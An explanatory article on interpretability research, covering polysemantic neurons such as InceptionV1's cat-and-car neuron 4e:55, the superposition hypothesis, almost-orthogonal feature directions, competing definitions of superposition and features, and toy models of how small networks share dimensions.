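# Superposition and the explanation of polysemantic neurons

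## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Superposition is the hypothesis that an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has units, because the properties share units. Researchers proposed it to explain why many neurons, the basic units of these networks, respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responds to both cats and cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, after the linguists' term for a word with several meanings. A neuron that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic.

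Neurons that respond to unrelated things are mainly a problem for interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Researchers can read every number inside a network, but it is hard to know what the numbers stand for. Studying single neurons seemed like the natural way to start, and it worked very well for some of them.

### Layers, neurons and directions

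A neural network calculates its output in stages called layers. An image classifier, for example, starts with the colour values of a photograph's pixels and ends with a score for each category it can recognise. Each layer in between computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Each number in the new list is the output of one neuron, called the neuron's activation for that input.

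To get that value, the neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. This is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time over a great many examples until the final outputs are good. So nobody decides what any particular neuron is for, and researchers have to find out afterwards.

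Neurons can also carry information jointly. In a made-up layer with two neurons, a photograph of a dog gives the activations 3 and 4, and a photograph of a car gives 4 and 0. On a graph with one axis per neuron, the dog is the point (3, 4) and the car is the point (4, 0). This graph shows the layer's activation space, which in a real network has hundreds or thousands of axes. The first neuron barely distinguishes the photographs, since it gives 3 for one and 4 for the other. But 0.8 times the first activation minus 0.6 times the second is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 for the dog and 3.2 − 0 = 3.2 for the car. The fixed pair of weights (0.8, −0.6) is a direction in activation space, and this weighted sum responds to the car and not the dog, which neither neuron does alone. A single neuron is also a direction, either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

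Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a dog's head or a mention of a city. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as any function that assigns one number to each input, and proposes that a network's features correspond to directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. It leans towards defining features as properties that a sufficiently large network would each give a dedicated neuron, but does not commit to that definition.

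If features are directions, there is reason to expect neurons to be meaningful ones, even though they are only a few of infinitely many, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neuron axes different from every other direction. Elhage and colleagues explain this by comparison with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model, where no such function acts on the individual entries. One could scramble the axes of an embedding with a random linear transformation and reverse the scrambling in the weights that come next, and the network would behave identically. The original axes therefore have no special status, and there is no point in asking what a particular one means. When a nonlinear function acts on each axis, the scrambling can no longer be reversed this way, and the layer has what they call a privileged basis. This makes features more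 likely to line up with neurons but does not force them to.

### Neuron 4e:55

Many neurons do seem to respond to a single feature. InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. One of its early layers contains neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues tested these curve detectors in seven ways. For instance, they drew artificial curves, and they rotated photographs and found that as one neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, based on their account of how the detectors work, and it behaved much like the original. The tests don't rule out a rare second trigger, but they are strong evidence that these neurons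 are monosemantic.

Unit 55 of a later layer, mixed4e, is the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (2017) first described it, using the technique named in its title. The procedure starts with an image of random noise. The computer calculates which small change of colour in each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, makes those changes, and repeats, under constraints that stop the image from turning into high-frequency static. The result is a picture of what activates the neuron. Collecting photographs to which the neuron responds strongly is easier, but they don't separate what activates the neuron from what happens to appear alongside it. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs on lawns, it may be responding to the lawn. An optimized picture avoids this problem because every element is there because it raised the activation.

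One run produces one picture, which may show only part of what the neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* therefore makes several pictures at once and penalises them for resembling each other. This can correct a wrong first impression. For example, a neuron in layer mixed4a first seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes, but the more varied pictures all showed fur, and some had no eyes. The photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon, which seems unrelated to dogs but had a colour and texture close to dog fur.

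Nobody found a texture that explained the responses of 4e:55. The varied pictures and the photographs both showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described the neuron in more detail, as responding to the eyes and whiskers of a cat's face, to furry legs, and to the shiny fronts of cars. They concluded that no subtle shared property explains these responses. If the neuron responded to two bright round spots side by side, for example, that would cover both eyes and headlights. But optimization would then produce bright spots, and nothing would push it to add whiskers, bodywork or legs.

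This is a good argument, but it has a weakness. *Feature Visualization* warns that the penalty on similarity can itself introduce unrelated objects, such as eyes, into the images. A car in an optimized image is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. But the neuron also responds to real photographs of cars, which were selected without any penalty.

### How common such neurons are

Researchers had doubts about single neurons before 4e:55 was described. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in the same layer. They picked out the images with the highest activation for a given neuron, and then those with the highest reading along a random direction, using images that the network had not seen in training. They did this for a small network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, an image classifier from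 2012.

In both cases the random directions gave rows of images that looked about as coherent as the neurons' rows. One random direction favoured digits with a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. Some of the neurons also needed an "or" in their descriptions. The paper concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons. It compared only a handful of rows, by eye and without a score. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) later scored neurons against labelled visual concepts, and found that the match dropped significantly after a random rotation of AlexNet's activation space. Neurons therefore match concepts better than arbitrary directions do, though this doesn't mean that each neuron responds to only one concept.

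Looking only at a neuron's strongest responses also makes it seem more selective than it is. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit whose top nine images all show human faces, but which also responds to the faces of cats and lions. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune collected, for each hidden neuron in a close relative of AlexNet, the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most. They sorted these into ten clusters by the network's own measure of similarity, averaged the 15 most typical images in each cluster, and started the optimization from each average instead of from noise.

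Training ties each neuron in the final layer to one category, and the pictures generated for each neuron showed different versions of that category. Those for the "grocery store" neuron showed rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. Two layers further back, one neuron's picture looked like a scuba diver merged with a turtle. The photographs used to produce it showed turtles, divers and sharks, but also bells, human faces and trucks. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that such neurons seem to be amalgams of very different concepts, and believed they were the first to report this.

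Neurons in language models also respond to unrelated things. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, 160 in all. They ran every prefix of every training sentence through the model (the first word, the first two words and so on) and kept the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns accounted for 65% to 80% of the prefixes.

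The figure of 3.6 may overstate how many unrelated things a neuron responds to, because the patterns can be related. In the one case that the paper prints in full, a neuron has two patterns, fragments that end in the word "press" and fragments about the news media, and several fragments carry both labels. The figure may also be too low, because it is based on only the top 25 fragments per neuron and excludes patterns that turned up only once or twice. A recent automated version of the exercise had similar results. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had language models propose explanations for a neuron, break them into single conditions and group the conditions by meaning. They count about 4.5 to 5.5 distinct concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

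The largest test came from OpenAI. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 text excerpts of 64 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on new text using only this description. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

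Most descriptions predicted their neurons' activations poorly. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had a description that explained more than half of the variance in their activations, which requires a correlation of about 0.7. A little over 1,000 reached 0.8. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons, using a weaker model to make the predictions, the average score was about 0.12.

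This does not mean that 98% of neurons are polysemantic. OpenAI's announcement of the same title gives two reasons why a short description may fail: the neuron may represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that humans have no word for. GPT-4 was also worse at the task than people were. The wording of the request seems to matter less, since Lee and colleagues tried four alternatives and found no significant difference overall when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions. Descriptions with high scores can also be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether neurons activate on all and only the inputs that match their descriptions, and found many errors even in the descriptions with the highest confidence.

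Still, according to the summary in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one acknowledged limit of the OpenAI test is that many neurons respond to five or six apparently unrelated things. How bad this makes neurons as units of study is unsettled. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares neurons with the output of sparse autoencoders, a tool built to find better units, and finds the neurons nearly as interpretable.

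### Twenty-five connections in one number

Polysemantic neurons are a problem for Olah and colleagues because they wanted to read a network's weights, not just catalogue its neurons. When the neurons at both ends of a connection have a clear meaning, the weight between them shows a small part of how the network works. InceptionV1's curve detectors, for example, receive positive weights from simpler curve detectors laid out along the path of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. These weights more or less describe a procedure: look for short pieces of curve that line up, and count pieces that bend the other way as evidence against. Olah and colleagues call a group of connected features like this a circuit.

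If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, there are 25 ways in which a meaning of the first could bear on a meaning of the second, but the network has a single weight for all of them. For example, the weight might be 0.7 between a neuron that responds to wheels, among other things, and one that responds to cars, among other things. The weight may be there because wheels are evidence of cars, while the other 24 pairings are side effects that weights elsewhere cancel out. It may instead be there for two of the pairings, or for nine, and it would still be 0.7. (In an image network, the connection is usually a small grid of numbers, one for each relative position, but the same grid has to serve all 25 pairings.) If the second neuron feeds a third with five meanings, there are 125 routes from a meaning of the first to a meaning of the third.

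Olah and colleagues still see hope for the work, since one can list the cases in which a polysemantic neuron activates and reason about its circuits up to a point. But they call these neurons a major challenge to their whole programme. That seems right, because the method depends on examining connections one at a time, which polysemantic neurons prevent.

### What the mixtures might have been

There were several possible explanations for a neuron like the diver-and-turtle one before any was accepted, and Nguyen and colleagues considered most of them.

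The images might share a property that people had failed to spot. "Something underwater" covers the turtles, divers and sharks but not the bells and trucks. To look for a common property, the researchers applied two methods that trace an activation back to the pixels responsible for it. One gave mostly noise, but the other highlighted rounded outlines, vaguely like a pair of goggles, in most of the images. Optimization also kept producing the same goggled turtle, even when it started from human faces or cars, which fits a neuron that responds to one odd property better than a neuron that responds to six different things. The researchers left the question open. Nobody can rule out a shared property for good, since someone may find it later, as happened with the fur and the spoon. But it is less plausible for a neuron like 4e:55, where optimization produces the whiskers and the car fronts in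 full detail.

The extra responses might also be noise, the errors of a neuron that detects one thing imperfectly. Such errors do occur. The "ostrich" neuron in the final layer is meant to recognise only ostriches, but it also responds strongly to some leopards and lizards. When optimization for a final-layer neuron starts from a cluster of such mistaken images, however, it often produces an image of the right category anyway, which reveals what the neuron mainly detects. The cars in the pictures for 4e:55 don't look like mistakes of this kind. The method could also mislead, because a clustering that groups turtles with divers will produce a blended picture whatever the neuron does.

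A neuron can also be multifaceted, meaning that it responds to different-looking cases of one thing. InceptionV1 has neurons for dogs' heads that respond whichever way the dog faces. Olah and colleagues found that the network detects left-facing and right-facing heads along two separate paths, which inhibit each other, and then joins them. Such a neuron differs from 4e:55 only because people judge, from what they know of the world, that dogs facing left and right belong together and that cats and cars do not. Olah and colleagues' glossary defines a polysemantic neuron as a multifaceted one whose facets are unrelated. The face unit that also responds to cats and lions is clearly multifaceted rather than polysemantic, but other cases will be less clear.

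The remaining possibility was that neurons are the wrong thing to look at. Szegedy and colleagues had already concluded this, and *Feature Visualization* concludes it more cautiously from 4e:55. In the two-neuron example above, the first neuron responds to both dogs and cars, but reading the layer along a better direction separates the two. This explanation was incomplete because it did not identify which directions to read, and *Feature Visualization* admits to having almost no idea how to choose them. It also did not explain why the curve detectors respond so cleanly to one feature while 4e:55 responds to a mix, even though both are in the same network and use the same ReLU.

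### A car detector spread over dog neurons

Olah and colleagues found their best clue in the weights. Layer mixed4c of InceptionV1, two layers before 4e:55, contains a clean car detector, whose weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The weights leading out of this neuron spread its signal over a number of neurons in the next layer that seem to be mainly dog detectors, although one would expect that layer to keep a car neuron or build something more elaborate out of it. The network has many dog detectors because classifying ImageNet images requires telling apart more than a hundred breeds.

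The network had a neuron that responded only to cars, and in the next layer it mixed cars with dogs. A mixed neuron would need no further explanation if the network had never separated the two, because they depended on the same earlier calculations. Since the network had already separated them, "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" concludes that polysemantic neurons are in some sense "deliberate", meaning that the mixing benefits the network. The paper suggests that mixing saves the neuron that a separate car detector would have used. A photograph seldom requires the car and dog signals at once, so a later layer can still distinguish them. The paper calls this phenomenon superposition.

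The circuit shows that, for this feature, the mixing was not inherited from an earlier confusion, which none of the previous observations could show. The claim that the mixing is useful is an inference. Training might also leave a feature spread over several neurons simply because nothing penalised the spreading, and inspecting the weights cannot show whether the spreading makes room for more features or is a harmless accident. The researchers had traced one such circuit in detail, in one network, and they were suitably careful, writing that the network spreads its features "presumably" to fit more of them in.

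## What superposition means and how it differs from polysemanticity

InceptionV1 spreads its car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. This helps the network only if later layers can recover the car signal. An exact definition of superposition therefore has to cover both how a layer stores features and how those features can be recovered.

### Activations as a sum of directions

The usual starting point is a simple formula. Each feature has a direction in activation space and, for any given input, a value, which is zero when the feature is absent. The layer's activations are the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. For n features with values f₁ to fₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ, the activations h are

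h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

In a layer with m neurons, h and every direction are lists of m numbers. If "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "car" has the direction (0, 1) in a two-neuron layer, a photograph with a cat value of 2 and a car value of 3 has the activations (2, 3). Researchers often write the directions as the columns of a matrix W.

As Elhage and colleagues point out, only this step has to be linear. Deciding whether a photograph contains a cat takes many nonlinear steps in earlier layers, and the formula describes only how the layer records the answer.

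The simplest way to read a feature is to multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and add up the results, as in the dog-and-car example. The same calculation on two directions of length 1 gives their overlap, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. Reading a feature this way gives its value plus an error. The error is the total of each other feature's value multiplied by its overlap with the feature being read. Researchers call this error interference, and it is zero when the directions are orthogonal.

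### Room for extra directions

A space with m dimensions holds at most m mutually orthogonal directions, because each new direction must be one that no combination of the earlier ones can produce. If a layer with m dimensions represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, but the overlap can be small. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) calls two directions almost orthogonal when their overlap is within a chosen tolerance of zero. A tolerance of 0.1 allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees.

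This tolerance doesn't make room for even a third direction in a plane, but it makes room for an enormous number in a space with many dimensions. The overlap of two directions is a sum of m small products, and for random directions the positive and negative products mostly cancel. The typical overlap is about 1/√m, which is 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.009 in the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3. Among a trillion random directions in GPT-3's space, almost certainly no two would overlap by more than 0.1. The number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a result that *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits to Kainen and Kůrková in 1993.

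Choosing directions at random works less well in smaller models. With 768 dimensions, about one random pair in 180 overlaps by more than the tolerance of 0.1, so the directions soon have to be arranged deliberately. Luisto notes that the best-known theorem on the subject, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, gives poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. The Welch bound shows that among any n directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For 7,680 directions in 768 dimensions, this minimum is only 0.034, but the bound doesn't guarantee that an arrangement this good exists.

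None of this shows that networks use the available space. Luisto measured the overlaps between the vectors that represent single tokens at the input of several language models. The average for the smallest GPT-2 was 0.27, far from the zero overlap of orthogonal vectors. This doesn't measure the overlap between feature directions, however, because a token's vector may be a sum of several features.

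Having room for the directions also doesn't guarantee that the features are usable. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) warns that a very large set of directions may be unreadable when many of them are active at once. If every overlap is 0.05, one other active feature with a value of 1 adds a negligible error of 0.05, but forty such features add an error of 2, which is larger than the value being read. Accounts of superposition therefore nearly always assume that features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

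### Overlap and recovery

Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions. Their stricter algebraic test is that WᵀW, the table of all overlaps between feature directions, has no inverse. This means that at least one direction is a combination of the others, which is always true when there are more directions than dimensions. But neither definition requires the features to be readable. A million random directions assigned to a layer with two neurons would pass the algebraic test but would be useless.

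Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, add the missing requirement, and the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopts their definition. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- Each feature's direction overlaps with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
- A single decoder, meaning a fixed rule that turns activations into estimates of the feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

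The measure of recovery is R², which is 1 minus the decoder's average squared error divided by the feature's variance. R² is 1 when recovery is perfect and 0 when the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average. A tolerance of 0.1 requires an R² of at least 0.9 for every feature.

This definition is stricter than "more features than dimensions" about how features are read, but a set no larger than the number of dimensions can still meet both of its conditions. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) in a plane are 60° apart and have an overlap of 0.5. Reading along these directions would give interference, but reading along (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15) recovers both values exactly. The pair meets both conditions even though it fails the algebraic test and the network has saved no dimensions. To separate out such cases, Shi and colleagues count the recoverable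 features per dimension, which they call the packing degree. Only a packing degree above 1 would mean that a network fits in extra features by sharing its neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

Overlap can also be useful. Prieto and colleagues point out that when two features tend to occur together, each one's interference can help to recover the other. In text, the word "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so if their directions overlap, an active "December" feature helps by raising the estimate for "Christmas".

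### Two features in one number

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is independently present (1) on 5% of inputs and absent (0) on the rest. The layer stores the first feature in the direction +1 and the second in the direction −1, so W = (1, −1) and the single activation is h = f₁ − f₂. The directions are opposite, so their overlap is as large as it can be.

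Shi and colleagues compare two decoders for this layer. The first estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The second is the best linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a number and add a constant. It estimates f₁ as 0.05 + h/2.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Activation h | ReLU estimate of f₁ | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
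| First only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Second only | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder is right except when both features are present. They then cancel out, and the decoder reports that neither is there. This happens with probability p², where p is the probability that one feature is present. The error counts once for each feature, so the total squared error is 2p², or 0.005. If the layer instead gave its only dimension to the first feature and always read the second as absent, the error would be p, or 0.05. Sharing the dimension therefore reduces the error by a factor of ten. The advantage shrinks as the features become more common and disappears at p = 0.5. (The comparison slightly favours sharing, because a decoder that guessed 0.05 for the missing feature would have an error of 0.0475.)

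Each feature has a variance of p(1 − p), or 0.0475, and the ReLU decoder's error is 0.0025, so R² is about 0.947. This counts as superposition at a tolerance of 0.1 but narrowly fails at 0.05, which would require each feature to be present on at most 4.76% of inputs. In borderline cases like this, whether a layer has superposition depends partly on the tolerance chosen.

The linear decoder reaches an R² of exactly 0.5, however rare the features are. It has to lower its estimate of f₁ at h = −1 by as much as it raises it at h = 1, even though f₁ is only absent, not negative, when the second feature is active alone. ReLU removes these meaningless negative estimates. Prieto and colleagues call a case like this non-linear superposition, because no linear decoder can meet the tolerance.

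Researchers often look for a feature by training a linear decoder, known as a linear probe, on a layer's activations. Shi and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't show that the feature is absent. Here, a linear probe would leave half of the feature's variance unexplained, even though a single ReLU recovers nearly all of it.

### Three colours in a plane

With more dimensions, the directions no longer have to be opposites. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of storing three colours in two dimensions. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87). These point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120° apart, and each pair has an overlap of −0.5. By the Welch bound, no arrangement of three directions in a plane can have a largest overlap below 0.5, ignoring sign.

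If a colour contains only red, with value t, reading along the three directions gives t for red and −t/2 each for green and blue. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the decoder recovers all three values exactly, however strong the red is.

Two colours at once are harder to decode. With red and green both at 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU decoder identifies the right colours but halves their values. With red at 1 and green at 0.2, the reading for green is −0.3, so the decoder misses green. But the resulting point, (0.9, 0.17), still determines both values. It lies in the third of the plane between the red and green directions, and with at most two colours present, only red at 1 and green at 0.2 can produce it. A decoder that first found which third of the plane the point was in could recover both values exactly.

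No decoder can recover every colour if red, green and blue can all be present at once. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of red, green and blue to a colour leaves its point unchanged. For example, a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) both have the activations (1/3, 0). White, with every value at 1, lands on the same point as black. If two colours share a point, nothing later in the network can separate them using that layer alone.

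How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If the three features are either present or absent and each is independently present on 5% of inputs, all three occur together on about one input in 8,000. The R² for each feature is then 0.972 with the ReLU decoder and 0.997 with the decoder that uses the thirds of the plane. The features are therefore in superposition by the two-condition definition, which uses the average error over the data. They would fail a test that required every combination to be recovered correctly. Claims about how many features a layer can hold often seem to conflict simply because they are based on different tests, decoders or assumptions about how many features are active at once.

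### Polysemantic neurons without superposition, and the reverse

Polysemanticity is about what single neurons respond to, which researchers can observe, while superposition is about the directions of features, which they usually have to infer. Either can occur without the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

Start with a layer in which one neuron represents cats and the other represents cars. Now rotate the two directions by 45°, so that "cat" becomes (0.71, 0.71) and "car" becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron rises for cats and falls for cars, and the second responds equally to both. Both neurons are polysemantic. Yet the overlap of the directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so there is no interference, and reading along each direction recovers its feature perfectly. Shi and colleagues use a rotation like this to show why a definition of superposition has to concern directions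 rather than neurons. Rotating the layer back would make every neuron monosemantic again, whereas no rotation could do that for five features in two dimensions. (The negative value means that this example describes a layer's numbers before ReLU, not after it.)

Such a layer would be much easier to interpret than one in superposition, because researchers would only have to find the right set of axes, and there would be no more axes than neurons. But they can't tell which kind of layer they have just from seeing that its neurons are polysemantic.

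Conversely, a layer without a privileged basis can have superposition without polysemantic neurons. The residual stream of a language model, a running total to which each layer adds its output, is usually treated as such a layer. Its features can outnumber its dimensions and overlap, since rotating all the feature directions together leaves every overlap unchanged. But, as with word embeddings, there is no point in asking what one of its axes responds to. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for layers with a privileged basis, so in their usage the residual stream has no neurons that could be polysemantic.

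In a layer that does have a privileged basis, if superposition represents more features than there are neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one feature. If each neuron took part in only one, there could be no more features than neurons. Whether those neurons look polysemantic depends on which features each one takes part in. A neuron for both "December" and "Christmas" would seem far less odd than one for cats and cars.

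Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define polysemanticity more strictly. They require that a neuron respond strongly to two distinct concepts and that changing its activation affect the network's behaviour for both. Most of the older studies recorded only what neurons responded to, so they establish only the first condition. Barez and colleagues also stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, and that observing polysemantic neurons doesn't prove it.

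### The linear representation hypothesis

The formula for h rests on an assumption about how networks store features, called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature has a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some features do. The weak form has good support. In word embeddings, for example, starting with the vector for "king", subtracting the vector for "man" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender has a direction. Researchers can also change a language model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations. The strong form faces counterexamples because some features can't be captured by a single direction.

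Elhage and colleagues argue that networks benefit from storing features linearly because most of their computation consists of weighted sums. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, but extracting most features stored in other ways would take several steps.

The linear representation hypothesis does not imply superposition. A layer with ten neurons and ten features on orthogonal directions fits the hypothesis. Finding a feature with a linear probe therefore supports the hypothesis but does not show whether the layer has more features than dimensions. Superposition, as defined here, assumes linear storage only for the features in question, so it requires only the weak form of the hypothesis. A few curved or otherwise complicated features would not refute superposition.

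Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that the hypothesis combines two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover each feature. The example with W = (1, −1) has the first property but not the second. They prove that reading k active features linearly at a fixed accuracy requires a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k². If the decoder can be any procedure, a result from compressed sensing shows that the number of dimensions only has to grow roughly in proportion to k. In both cases, the total number of features can be exponentially larger than the number of dimensions.

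The decoder therefore deserves close attention in any claim about a real network. The definition of superposition allows any decoder, including a slow search through possible combinations of features, but the next layer of a network can only take weighted sums and apply a simple nonlinear function. That is enough to decode the two-feature example, but in other cases a researcher might recover a feature that the network itself cannot easily use.

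### What counts as a feature

Every version of the definition counts features, but researchers do not agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and find problems with all of them:

- **Any function of the input.** This is simple, but it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". Elhage and colleagues think that real features are more basic than such mixtures, partly because the same ones keep appearing in different networks.
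- **A property that humans can understand.** This fits the examples that researchers have found so far. But a network that predicts how proteins fold might discover an important chemical structure that nobody yet understands, and that should count as a feature too.
- **A property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.** Curve detectors qualify because they appear in one vision model after another. Elhage and colleagues admit that this definition, the one they lean towards, is slightly circular.

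The definition of a feature determines whether there is anything to explain. If any function counts, then "cat or car" is a feature, and InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 may be monosemantic. Superposition also becomes trivial, because a layer with one neuron for cats and one for cars also contains "cat plus car", "cat minus car" and endless other mixtures that can be read from it. If only understandable properties count, the number of features depends partly on human vocabulary. If a feature is a property that a large enough network would give its own neuron, superposition means that a small network packs together what a larger one would keep apart. This fits the idea that polysemantic neurons save space, but nobody can say how large is large enough. If ever larger networks kept splitting "dog" into finer features, there would be no final number of features to compare with the number of dimensions.

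*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tries to find the basic features without appealing to either humans or larger networks. It compares sets of features by how many features each set contains and how many of them the most complicated input needs. A larger set can allow shorter descriptions, just as a language with a word for "cat beside a car" can describe that scene in one word instead of two. The main result is that if a set describes every input exactly and its features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller set that still describes every input must use at least twice as many features for some input. This gives a principled reason to prefer one set over another, but it depends on the activations being an exact sum of a few features, which is a strong assumption about a trained network.

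The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that researchers use it both for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, and for the part of the network that represents it, such as a neuron or a direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists more uses and attributes them to disagreement about the right level of analysis, not just loose wording.

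The two senses of "feature" can give different counts. Garg and colleagues treat a feature as a function of the text that exists whether or not any model represents it. Barez and colleagues treat it as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and affects the model's behaviour. A property that a decoder can recover but the network never uses can count as a feature in superposition in the first sense but not in the second. Recovering more features than dimensions would therefore show that the layer holds them, but showing that the network uses them would take further experiments.

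In a trained network, researchers face all these problems together, because they have neither the list of features nor the directions that the definition requires. They have both in a toy model, a very small network trained on artificial data, because they choose the features themselves and can read the directions from the weights.

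## How a small trained network produces pure and mixed neurons

Researchers could not tell from InceptionV1's weights whether the network gains anything by spreading its car signal over dog neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied this question in 2022 using networks small enough to understand completely. They chose the features, trained the networks and looked at which features ended up sharing dimensions. They could also check whether sharing was useful or just harmless by calculating the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, for other arrangements.

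### Data with known features

Each input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. If S is 0.9, each feature is present in 10% of inputs. Each feature also has an importance, I, which sets how heavily an error in that feature counts. In an ImageNet classifier, for example, a floppy-ear detector would have high importance because so many categories are dog breeds.

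These choices reflect three assumptions about real data: most features are absent from most inputs, there are more useful features than neurons, and some features matter more than others. Elhage and colleagues think of the list as the activations of an imagined larger network with a neuron for every feature. The experiment tests whether a smaller layer can hold the same information.

The toy model first compresses the feature values x into m numbers, h = Wx, which is the same sum of feature directions as before. The model then produces an estimate x′ of the original list. Elhage and colleagues compared two versions:

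Linear model: x′ = WᵀWx + b

ReLU output model: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying h by Wᵀ means reading each feature along its own direction. The bias b is a constant for each feature, which training sets along with W. If a feature has no direction, its bias can supply the feature's average value as a guess. A negative bias can cancel small false readings. The loss adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features, weighted by importance:

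L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The loss has no term that rewards sharing dimensions, so if trained networks consistently share them, they do so because sharing reduces their errors. But the task favours keeping as many features as possible, whereas training a classifier penalises only wrong categories.

### Feature benefit and interference

For the linear model, Elhage and colleagues adapted a result by Saxe and colleagues on networks without nonlinear functions. Training such a network roughly minimises

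Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of a feature's direction, Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the overlap of two directions, and the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as features get directions of length 1, and the paper calls this effect feature benefit. The second sum is the loss from interference, to which positive and negative overlaps of the same size add equally.

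Suppose there are two equally important features and one dimension. If one feature takes the whole dimension, the loss is 1 because the other feature is missing. If the features have the directions +1 and −1, both are represented, but they interfere with each other and the loss is 2. Shortening both directions to 0.71 lowers the loss to 1, which is the minimum. A linear model never achieves a lower loss by representing more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are. With m dimensions, it keeps the m most important features, much as principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions in which data vary most.

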